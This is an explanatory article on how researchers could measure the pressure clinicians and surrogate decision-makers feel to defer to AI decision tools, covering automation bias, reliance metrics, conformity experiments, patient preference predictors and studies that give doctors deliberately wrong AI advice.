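# Measuring the pressure clinicians feel to follow AI decision tools before the tools are widely used

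## Three reasons for following an AI recommendation, and how to tell them apart

Clinical decision support tools turn a patient's data into advice for the clinician. Some mark a possible cancer on an X-ray, some warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, and some recommend a treatment. The clinician normally makes the final decision. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as a reviewer who accepts, rejects or revises what the tool produces. This review protects the patient only if the clinician feels able to reject the tool's advice. Perceived pressure to defer is a person's sense that they ought to, or must, follow an AI recommendation regardless of their own judgement. Doctors and nurses can feel it, and so can relatives who decide for a patient who cannot. Researchers can try to measure this pressure in small controlled studies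 before a tool is widely used, but they first have to separate it from people's other reasons for following a recommendation.

Suppose a doctor in intensive care is treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. His blood pressure keeps falling, and she plans to give another litre of fluid. The AI tool recommends giving no more fluid and starting a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. She starts the vasopressor.

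A doctor who follows an AI tool's recommendation to start a vasopressor instead of giving more fluid may have done so for any of three reasons, and the medical record would show the same order at the same time in each case. She may have gone back to the chart, seen how much fluid the patient had already received and how his oxygen level was dropping, and concluded that the tool was right. She may have been covering twelve beds and accepted the recommendation without opening the chart. Or she may have read the chart twice and still thought fluid was the better choice, but started the vasopressor because she did not want to be the doctor who had overruled the tool if the patient died.

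### Pressure, trust and automation bias

Most research on how people use AI advice has focused on trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as an observable behaviour. People can rely on advice without trusting its source. A customer may distrust a bank adviser, for example, and still decide that following the advice is best. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that a person may have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. A trust questionnaire will therefore miss a good deal of pressure, because the doctor who wanted to give fluid might score the tool low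 on trust and still follow it every time.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and so to accept its errors or overlook problems it misses. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. The doctor commits an error of commission if she gives the vasopressor because the tool recommended it and it is wrong for this patient. She commits an error of omission if she waits for the tool to raise an alarm about a second patient and, when it doesn't, fails to notice that he is getting worse. AHRQ links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workload.

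In automation bias, the clinician usually has not noticed that anything is wrong, whereas a clinician under pressure may have noticed and followed the recommendation anyway. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a prompt to check the chart could help a doctor who never opened it but would not help one who has read it twice and worries about the consequences of disagreeing.

### Where the pressure could come from

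Clinicians mention fear of blame most readily as a source of pressure. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of the 20 health professionals worried about the medico-legal consequences of not following an AI tool. Pressure also comes from managers and logged overrides. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) were uneasy about disagreeing with a recommendation that stays in the patient's electronic record. Colleagues can exert pressure simply by using the tool. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found, outside medicine, that going against a group's norm on AI use is more likely to bring regret than following it. Patients may also follow the AI rather than the clinician. In the online experiment reported in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, 47.9% of participants followed a radiologist who rated a scan as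 less worrying than the AI did, compared with 63% to 64.5% in the other conditions.

The remaining source is the belief that one ought to obey whoever is more likely to be right. Clinicians can feel this pressure even without a manager, lawyer or anxious patient involved. The fullest account of it comes from skin cancer clinics. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 30 clinicians: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, the technicians who photograph and screen skin. Twenty-six were from Australia and New Zealand, and most of the 30 had already used or tested imaging tools that contain AI.

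The argument about duty is the researchers' own interpretation. Clinicians must treat patients on the best available information. If a clinic presents the AI as an expert guide that staff should consult before they form a view, it makes the tool the authority on the question. Clinicians then find it hard to justify ignoring the output, and their duty to the patient becomes a duty to follow the AI.

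The interviewees mostly resisted this. Many preferred to reach their own diagnosis and then check it against the AI, and they seemed more comfortable overruling the AI when they used it that way. One dermatologist would cut out a suspicious lesion even if the AI rated it benign. Partridge and colleagues attribute the resistance to the views that the tools of the day were not accurate enough to create an obligation to follow them, and that clinicians remain accountable whatever the tool recommends. The interviews ran from October 2023 to February 2024, and the point about accuracy weakens as the tools improve. The researchers describe the clinician's freedom to overrule the AI as ethically precarious once the AI is more accurate than the clinician. Their study gives a reason to expect pressure but does not measure it.

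Some feelings of obligation are justified. In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue that physicians have no right to ignore a tool that demonstrably helps patients, but have a right, and sometimes a duty, to depart from its recommendation when they have arguments that it is not the best for the individual patient. On this view, doctors are right to feel obliged to consider the AI's advice, but not to feel obliged to follow it against good reasons.

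Clinicians can also feel watched by an AI tool without deferring to it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases of complicated sepsis, most of them with AI advice. One physician reported that "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and that this led to more time spent thinking about the patient. A questionnaire about scrutiny would pick up this physician's discomfort but miss the more careful thought that followed. To detect deference, researchers also have to look at what clinicians do.

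### What agreement rates leave out

The easiest behaviour to count is agreement, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation. Much of it may be coincidence, because the doctor would have made the same choice alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a decision before the advice and another one after it. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two rates describe what is left:

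- correct-switch rate = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person changed to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right)
- correct-hold rate = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong)

Papers often label the correct-switch rate RAIR (relative AI reliance) and the correct-hold rate RSR (relative self-reliance). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the same counts as formulas. An invented set of 100 cases, each with one right option and one wrong one, shows how these rates work.

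| Before the advice | Cases | Final decision is right | Final decision matches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, AI right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Doctor wrong, AI wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 89 |

The 89% agreement rate overstates how much the doctor relied on the AI, because they already agreed in 70 cases and she changed her answer in only 19. Her correct-switch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her correct-hold rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. A doctor who always followed the AI would have a correct-switch rate of 100% and a correct-hold rate of 0%, and the two rates would be reversed for a doctor who never followed it.

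These rates are much more informative than agreement, but they don't show why the doctor switched. In four cases she gave up a right answer for a wrong one. She may have found the AI's recommendation convincing, stopped checking, or felt she had no choice. The reasons for the fifteen good switches are just as unclear.

Real data also leave it unclear why clinicians follow AI recommendations. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings of ear images, and they switched to the AI's answer in 395 of the 499. When they switched, the final diagnosis was right 96% of the time. Otology professors switched in 66% of their disagreements and senior residents in 84%. Residents may switch more because they know less or because they feel less entitled to disagree, and the figures are consistent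 with both explanations. Among the sepsis physicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues gave a single recommended treatment, the share choosing exactly the AI's plan rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it. The rise was not significantly different for good and poor advice, which is a warning about over-reliance but doesn't show its cause.

### Comparing what people do with what they privately believe

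Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two kinds of social influence. Under informational influence, a person accepts what someone else reports as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to someone else's expectations and may say things they do not believe. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation because they found it convincing has responded to information, while one who follows it despite disagreeing has responded to an expectation.

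Deutsch and Gerard considered a measuring instrument that contradicts a person's own eyes, and thought its influence could hardly be normative except very indirectly. If AI tools are like that, the normative pressure comes from the people around the tool. However, their definition of normative influence also covers the expectations a person has of themselves, so it can include the pressure felt by a clinician who thinks a good doctor heeds the most accurate source. Some AI systems may also be less like measuring instruments. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) set out to test whether several AI agents that agree exert normative influence of their own.

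Letting people answer in private can expose normative influence. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated one student among seven to nine others who had secretly agreed to give wrong answers to an easy question about the length of lines. In one variation, 14 students wrote their answers down instead of announcing them. They answered incorrectly on 12.5% of the trials in which the majority was wrong, about a third of the error rate among students who answered aloud. Asch did not claim that the difference was statistically conclusive, because the group was so small. The privacy was also imperfect, since 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

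Deutsch and Gerard got a larger effect by changing what was expected of students while keeping the information the same. The students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and saw false signals that they took to be the other participants' answers. Some were also told that the five best groups would win theatre tickets, so one member's mistake would hurt the whole group's chances. These students made an average of 12.47 errors in the direction of the false signals, compared with 5.92 in the group not told about tickets. Seven of the 15 students in the ticket condition mentioned, unprompted, that they felt an obligation to the group, while nobody in the comparison condition did.

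The same contrast can be applied to clinical decisions. The metric proposed here, deference against own judgement, is the share of cases in which a person follows the AI's advice even though the belief they state privately after seeing the advice disagrees with it. The belief must be recorded after the advice, because comparing the action with an earlier belief would count every honest change of mind as deference. The common metrics in the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed compare decisions with the AI's advice or with the correct answer, and leave out private belief.

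Suppose two hospitals both produce the results in the table above. At the first, the doctor's private belief changed along with her decision in all 19 switches, so the rate of deference against own judgement is zero. At the second, the doctor's belief changed in only 9 of the switches. In the other 10 she followed the AI but privately still preferred her first answer, which makes the rate 10% of all cases. That rate is low because she and the AI agreed so often to begin with. She still disagreed with the AI after its advice in 21 cases, these 10 and the 11 in which she kept her own answer, and she gave way in nearly half of them. Researchers should report both figures but not treat either as a measure of harm, since the AI may have been right in most of the cases where she gave way.

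The method depends heavily on how researchers ask. If they ask "What would you have done on your own reading?", a doctor may name her first idea even if she now thinks the AI knows better. "Which option do you now believe is best for this patient?" is a better question because it asks about her current belief. She must also believe that no manager will see her answer. Even then, the method cannot distinguish a doctor who was persuaded from one who didn't check, because a doctor who clicked without reading will probably name the AI's choice as her own belief. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence, such as whether she opened the chart or whether she catches a wrong recommendation planted as a test.

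Partial compliance is harder to score, because a doctor who moves partway towards the AI's recommendation may be improving on it or giving in to pressure to follow it. When the single recommendation was poor, many of the physicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues chose a plan one step away from it on a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses, and those neighbouring plans were often better.

Another problem with asking for a decision before showing the advice is that it may strengthen doctors' resistance to pressure. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, when students in the anonymous condition first wrote their own answer on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, influenced errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. Even writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial reduced the figure to 3.90. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected an initial decision,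 which is needed to calculate the correct-switch and correct-hold rates. If doctors react as those students did, the results will understate how often they give way on an ordinary shift, when nobody asks them to commit first. A study can check for this by not asking some participants for an initial decision.

### Why the timing matters

These comparisons only work if clinicians still form their own view. Some of the experienced melanographers in the study by Partridge and colleagues had noticed newer colleagues using the AI as their guide from the beginning, and one interviewee recalled relying on it most when she had just started. In the survey *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, 81.4% of respondents feared that people would come to accept AI recommendations without reflection over time. If that happens, clinicians would have no separate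 judgement to act against, so deference against own judgement could fall towards zero while agreement approaches 100%. A hospital may also have no ward without the tool to compare with by then. These are reasons to measure pressure before wide use, as researchers have already proposed for a tool that would predict the treatment wishes of incapacitated patients.

One drawback of measuring early is that a study may find little pressure from colleagues simply because they have not yet started using the tool. *Would I regret being different?* found that choosing AI brought extra regret, and that this aversion weakened when AI use was the norm. Before rollout, no such norm exists on the ward, and a doctor who overrules the tool is following usual practice.

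## A tool that predicts an incapacitated patient's wishes

The debate about patient preference predictors includes one call to measure, before a tool is widely used, how much pressure people feel to defer to it. These predictors are statistical or AI tools that estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Their users would be surrogates, the people who decide for such patients, whether relatives or clinicians.

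*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann, Allen and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Doctors resuscitated her, but lack of oxygen had severely injured her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had no advance directive, a written record of her treatment wishes, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

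### The surrogate's task

In cultures that put a high value on individual choice, surrogates are usually expected to follow the substituted judgment standard, which means choosing what the patient would choose if able to. In *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) write that clinical ethicists ask, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" The main alternative is to choose whatever is best for the patient, and the two can conflict. If a husband believes that more treatment would be good for his wife but is sure she would have refused it, he should refuse it under substituted judgment.

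Surrogates often get the patient's wishes wrong. Howard and colleagues, in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, cite studies in which surrogates predicted whether a loved one would accept or refuse a treatment in a hypothetical scenario. They were right 54% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier conversations between patient and surrogate did not improve accuracy, and physicians did worse than families.

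Deciding for a patient can also distress the surrogate. In one study that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of surrogates who made decisions for loved ones in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress. Among those who made end-of-life decisions, the figure was nearly 82%. Kusterbeck reports that surrogates may feel responsible for a death if they stop treatment and feel bad about what the patient goes through if they continue. They have good reason to welcome help, and may also be tempted to hand the decision over.

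### Two kinds of predictor

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor based on population data. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various medical situations and record facts such as age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would learn how these facts correlate with people's choices and use those correlations to estimate the wishes of patients who never took the survey. For S, it might show that most young women with her background would not want artificial feeding to continue.

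Critics objected that such a prediction gives little information about S as an individual, with her own values and reasons. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, in 2024. The P4 would be a large language model further trained on text written by or about one person. This could include health records, questionnaires about values, emails, social media posts and browsing history, and developers could give the medically relevant material more weight. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how strong and certain that preference is, and how much the patient would want the family involved. It might predict that S herself would want the feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not.

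The P4 is still in development, according to *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

### How accurate are the prototypes?

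Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues published a related prototype in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It predicted preferences about resuscitation, using different machine-learning methods from those planned for the P4. Earp and colleagues report that its mean accuracy reached 70.6%, which is as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng had GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that is now old, infer patients' treatment choices from a limited number of sample answers. Its accuracy was similar, at about 70% in the two main experiments.

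A higher figure comes from a Singapore study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people in four workshops trained an AI agent to speak for them in decisions about future care. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, the participants worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to terminal illness and family conflict, and agreed with the agent in 86.7% of decisions. They chose before seeing the agent's recommendation, so their agreement in each round could not have come from deferring to it. However, they could correct the agent between rounds, which an incapacitated patient cannot do. They disagreed with it over family guilt, affordability and the real odds of recovery.

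All these figures measure how well a prediction matches a person's own answer, not how a surrogate responds to the prediction. None of the participants in the Singapore workshops was acting as a surrogate.

Accuracy still matters to the question of pressure because it affects how much a surrogate gains by deferring to the tool. Suppose a treatment decision has two options, the surrogate is right 68% of the time (the top of the range above), and the surrogate's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The table shows what would happen in 100 such decisions with a tool as accurate as the *NEJM AI* prototype and with a more accurate one.

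| In 100 decisions | Tool right 70.6% of the time | Tool right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and tool disagree | 43 | 37 |
| Tool is right in the disagreement | 23 | 27 |
| Surrogate is right in the disagreement | 20 | 10 |

With the less accurate tool, a surrogate who always deferred to it would be right in 23 of the 43 disagreements, little better than chance. The net gain would be two or three right decisions in every 100, even if the surrogate and the tool tended to make the same mistakes. With the better tool, the net gain would be 17 in every 100. Pressure to follow a tool like the existing prototype would therefore do patients little good on average, but there would be a much stronger case for following a tool that was right 85% of the time.

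Earp and colleagues hope for accuracy of about 85%. They cite a study in which AI agents trained on interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's answers to a general social survey. The study's 85% figure is the share of answers the agents got right divided by the share that people themselves repeated two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for example, an agent with a score of 85% would have matched 68% of their answers. The survey also wasn't about medical treatment.

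Nobody can check a prediction for a real incapacitated patient, because the patient may die without regaining capacity or may have changed by the time they recover. Researchers therefore test predictors on people who can still say what they would want in hypothetical scenarios. Correct-switch and correct-hold rates require a known right answer, so researchers can calculate them only in these studies. Measuring deference against own judgement requires knowing only the surrogate's private belief, which researchers could also record during a real decision.

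### Why surrogates might find it hard to disagree

According to Earp and colleagues, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that the P4 would offer a direct, quantitative "answer" to families and clinical teams struggling with a morally and emotionally complex choice, who would then feel they ought to go along with it. The 2024 proposal also acknowledged that surrogates might give the P4 undue weight, because language models can sound very confident whether or not they have good grounds. It suggested having the tool state how uncertain each prediction is.

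A personalised tool might also sound like the patient. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, warn that a fine-tuned model could use the patient's usual words and phrases while its answer reflected the most common view in its original training data. A daughter might find it harder to question a paragraph that sounds like her father than to question a percentage.

Vasiliki Rahimzadeh objects that surrogates who disagree with the prediction may struggle to speak up for their own view, because they feel they now carry a heavier burden of proof. Earp and colleagues also discuss this objection. Without the tool, a son could say that his mother would have hated a treatment, but with it he may feel he has to explain why his memory of her is better evidence than a model trained on twenty years of her emails.

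Critics also fear that an accurate tool would create a moral or legal duty to comply. If surrogates must choose what the patient would have chosen, and the tool is the best available evidence of that, following it can seem like part of their job. Starke and Jox think it unrealistic that surrogates would be "able and allowed" to disregard a tool proven to be more accurate. In their view, the tool's prediction would then determine the decision in practice. Partridge and colleagues made a similar argument about skin cancer tools, but the pressure could be greater on surrogates because rejecting the prediction can look like overruling the patient, whereas a dermatologist can appeal to the patient's interests when overruling an AI.

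This argument assumes that respecting a patient means satisfying their treatment preferences. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) questions both that assumption and whether a P4-based judgment can respect the autonomy of someone who has already lost capacity. If these doubts are right, a surrogate would have other things to consider even with a very accurate prediction.

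Surrogates may also follow the tool because doing so is a relief. Starke and Jox expect distressed families and professionals to be tempted to delegate their judgement. Earp and colleagues hope that the P4 will ease surrogates' distress by making them feel that they are not solely responsible for the decision. Researchers would need to distinguish this relief from perceived pressure to defer, since a surrogate who gladly hands over the decision doesn't feel forced. That may be difficult, because the more a surrogate leaves the decision to the tool, the more personal responsibility they take on by overruling it.

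### How the proposal's supporters reply

Earp and colleagues reply that families would not have to use the P4. They could decide how to engage with its output, or ignore it if they wanted to avoid justifying a disagreement with it. They make an exception for patients known to have wanted the tool used, for whom using it should be the presumptive option. That exception makes sense under substituted judgment, but it removes some of the family's freedom in the cases where disagreeing with the tool would feel most like disobeying the patient.

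The supporters also want hospital policies to keep families and medical teams responsible for the decision, and counselling for families that presents the tool's output as one more source of evidence. These measures would stop a hospital from formally handing the decision to the tool. They may do less to reduce the pressure to follow it. The intensive care doctor who feared overruling the AI was fully responsible for her patient, and whoever remains responsible can be blamed for ignoring the prediction.

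In discussing the burden of proof, Earp and colleagues point out that families and clinicians already disagree often, and that each side has to give reasonable evidence for its view. But the P4 would change the balance between them. Today, relatives can usually claim to know the patient better than the medical team does. A clinician with a personalised prediction could challenge that claim.

Earp and colleagues see a possible benefit in these disputes. A surrogate who has to explain a disagreement might notice that money, grief or personal values are influencing the decision. They acknowledge that the conflict could also be stressful and call for careful testing. A study could test whether the extra demand for reasons improves the decision or wears the surrogate down, provided it records both what surrogates decide and how free they felt.

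### The exchange about measuring pressure

The proposal to measure pressure appears in a footnote to the 2026 reply. An anonymous reviewer had objected that even a fully optional P4 might make surrogates feel obliged to use it, and thought the distress of staff who believe a patient's wishes are being ignored would make this worse. The reviewer called the P4 "sort of a Pandora's box", because its influence could become widespread and hard to quantify once it was in clinical use, but conceded that they had no good argument that the problem was insurmountable.

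Earp and colleagues agreed that this was a possible risk. To reduce it, they proposed first introducing the P4 on a small scale in carefully controlled studies, and collecting qualitative and quantitative data on such things as "perceived pressures to defer to the P4". Researchers could then build evidence about likely outcomes under different real-world conditions before the P4 is widely used.

This plan is sensible, but it addresses pressure to defer to the tool, while the reviewer was concerned about pressure to use it. One family might feel unable to refuse a prediction that the hospital offers but free to disagree with it. Another might ask for the prediction willingly and then feel trapped by the result. A study that includes only families who accepted the offer would miss those who refused. To find out whether the others had felt able to refuse, it would have to ask about the offer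 as well as the prediction.

The pressure from staff that the reviewer describes is also hard to reproduce on a small scale. A nurse might read that a patient would probably have refused ventilation, yet have to keep ventilating him because his wife insists. The wife may sense the nurse's distress even if no one mentions the tool. In an early study, staff know that the tool is experimental and may take its prediction less seriously. To capture this pressure, researchers would have to include staff in the study as well as the surrogate and the tool.

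Early data would only partly solve the problem of measuring the tool's influence later. Researchers could use the data as a baseline and repeat the same measurements after adoption. But a rise in agreement with the tool might then reflect better predictions as well as more pressure, and, as with tools for clinicians, the two would be harder to separate once use was widespread. Small studies can show whether pressure arises under the conditions tested, but hospitals would need to keep measuring it to detect any later growth.

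The footnote also doesn't specify how much pressure would be too much. Without a limit set in advance, almost any result could support going ahead with more counselling. Ideally, people with no stake in the tool would set that limit, since one author, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, founded and owns Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

### What surrogates, patients and physicians have said

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. The interviewer described a preference predictor and asked what they thought of it. Twenty-one moderately or strongly supported the idea if it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. One liked having a "road map" to start from, and another found it reassuring that other people had contributed to the tool, which would make a surrogate less alone.

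Most participants insisted that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the prediction. One woman who was making decisions for her critically ill brother said the choice would still belong to the loved one, whatever the tool recommended. Another participant, who was very enthusiastic about the idea, worried that making the tool compulsory would take power from surrogates and patients. Several feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care if surrogates did not control it.

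These answers suggest that surrogates expect to feel free to disagree, but the tool was hypothetical. None of the 26 had seen a prediction that contradicted their view while a doctor waited for an answer. Some said they would not need the tool because they already knew what the patient wanted. Howard and colleagues note that such confidence is often mistaken but seems to protect surrogates from distress. They add that a prediction that contradicts the surrogate's view might undermine this confidence.

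Patients may want the tool to have more authority than surrogates would give it. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred methods that predicted their wishes more accurately over methods that spared their families stress. Some of the pressure on a surrogate could therefore come from the patient's own wishes, and a study that counted all such pressure as harm would misclassify these cases.

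Howard and colleagues also suggest using the prediction as a "soft" default, in which clinicians propose the predicted treatment and go ahead unless the surrogate objects. This could help a surrogate who has no idea what the patient would have wanted. But a surrogate who disagreed with the prediction would have to object to a plan, which might add to the burden of proof that worries Rahimzadeh. A controlled study could compare this approach with having surrogates state their own view before they see the prediction.

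Physicians seem more hesitant than surrogates. Earp and colleagues describe a study by Benzinger and colleagues of German anaesthesiologists and internists, who worried that AI preference predictors could not explain their predictions and would neglect the individual patient. They also thought the tools might make decisions more objective and save time. Their reluctance might make it easier for a family to disagree with the tool, at least at first, but physicians' general attitudes do not show what they would say to a family that rejected its prediction.

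None of this research measured how much pressure people felt to defer to the tool. The prototype studies compared predictions with people's own answers, and the interviews asked about a tool that nobody had used. Earp and colleagues mention forthcoming results on how accurate the P4 would have to be before patients and relatives were willing to use it, but being willing to use a tool is different from feeling free to disagree with it.

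A study that measures the pressure will need to word its questions carefully, because some surrogates do not follow the substituted judgment standard, under which they choose what the patient would have chosen. Several of the people Howard and colleagues interviewed chose what they thought best for the patient instead. The question "Which option do you now believe is best for this patient?" works for a doctor choosing between fluid and a vasopressor, but it may not show whether a surrogate has deferred to the tool. A husband who answers "more treatment" and then follows a prediction that his wife would have refused it may be respecting her wishes. He has deferred against his own judgement only if he still believes she would have wanted the treatment.

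## Experiments that give doctors deliberately wrong AI advice

Researchers have many times given doctors deliberately wrong AI advice, known as planted errors, about X-rays, mammograms and written cases to see who follows it. The results show how often doctors follow bad advice, but seldom whether pressure played a part. Researchers have not yet run the equivalent experiment on surrogates, which would mean giving them a prediction they think is wrong.

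### How a planted-error experiment works

The researchers start with cases whose right answer they already know, perhaps because later tests settled the diagnosis. For each case, a doctor records a first answer, sees the AI's advice, and then records a second answer. The researchers set beforehand the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, and the doctor does not know which ones they are. The correct-hold rate is the share of cases in which the doctor keeps the right answer, counting only those where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

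Researchers could instead study the mistakes a real tool makes on its own, but a good tool makes few. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this method and collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians. The AI was wrong in 92 of them, and the physician had begun with the right answer in only 48 of those 92, so the correct-hold rate is based on 48 decisions. Planting errors in 30% of the cases would have produced about 220 wrong recommendations.

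Planted errors have to be believable, but doctors must be able to detect them from the information provided. An absurd recommendation tests only whether the doctor is paying attention, and an undetectable error doesn't test judgement. Researchers also have to avoid attaching wrong advice only to hard cases, since doctors would do worse on those anyway. They can shuffle the advice so that, for the same case, some doctors get right advice and others get wrong advice.

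In many experiments, researchers show doctors the advice together with the case, without first asking for their own answer. They then compare accuracy on cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice. This avoids the problem Deutsch and Gerard found, that people who write down their own answer become more resistant to influence. But the researchers cannot tell which doctors would have been right without the AI, so they cannot calculate a correct-hold rate.

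### Mammograms with false AI ratings

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a study that did not ask doctors for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next.

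The radiologists used a program that loaded each mammogram, appeared to analyse it and displayed a suggested category with a heatmap. They believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the program was a simulation. Its suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave it credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
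|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an average inexperienced radiologist got two or three right and a very experienced one got five or six. The inexperienced group was correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong, roughly as if they had accepted four in five suggestions whether or not they were correct. The very experienced radiologists could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. They were also much less likely to follow a suggestion that put the mammogram in too high a category, with an average bias score of 1.2 compared with 4.0 in the inexperienced group.

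The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% doesn't measure how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the study had no comparison with readings done without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the radiologists would have rated only half of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by much less than the full drop. The figure for the very experienced group comes from only five people.

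Dratsch suggested several safeguards in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. They included showing how confident the system is in each output and making sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability may well make radiologists check more carefully, but it could also make them more afraid of being blamed for overruling the AI.

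### Advice from a machine and advice from a colleague

Doctors might follow wrong advice whoever gives it. To test this, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant got wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases.

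Wrong advice did similar harm under both labels. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Individuals varied widely. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected all the wrong advice. For the other physicians, these figures were 42% and 17%.

The AI label did not make wrong advice more harmful in this experiment, as it should have if doctors felt a special obligation to obey an AI. However, the experiment was anonymous and run on the web, so nobody would learn that a particular doctor had disagreed. Doctors might also follow AI and human advice at equal rates for different reasons. For example, a doctor might follow a senior radiologist out of respect and an AI system because checking it takes time.

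The radiologists' opinions of the advice were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. They rated its quality lower when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice harmed their diagnoses just as much whatever source they thought it came from. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect the radiologists' real opinions. They also found that physicians who relied on wrong advice were less confident. Some may have followed the advice while doubting it, but low confidence could equally mean that they found the case hard.

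### Explanations and citations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues used a systematically biased AI model to test whether doctors are better at spotting its mistakes when they can see its reasons. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's illness. They first judged two cases without AI to set a baseline, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different forms of AI assistance.

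McKnight's Senior Living reports that the participants' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, but this 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for in the explanations.

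Researchers have found much the same with drug treatment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) cites an earlier experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect users from intentionally poor recommendations. In the 2023 study itself, adding an explanation did not significantly increase adherence compared with the AI's suggestion alone. Several participants said the factors listed in the explanations made no physiological sense.

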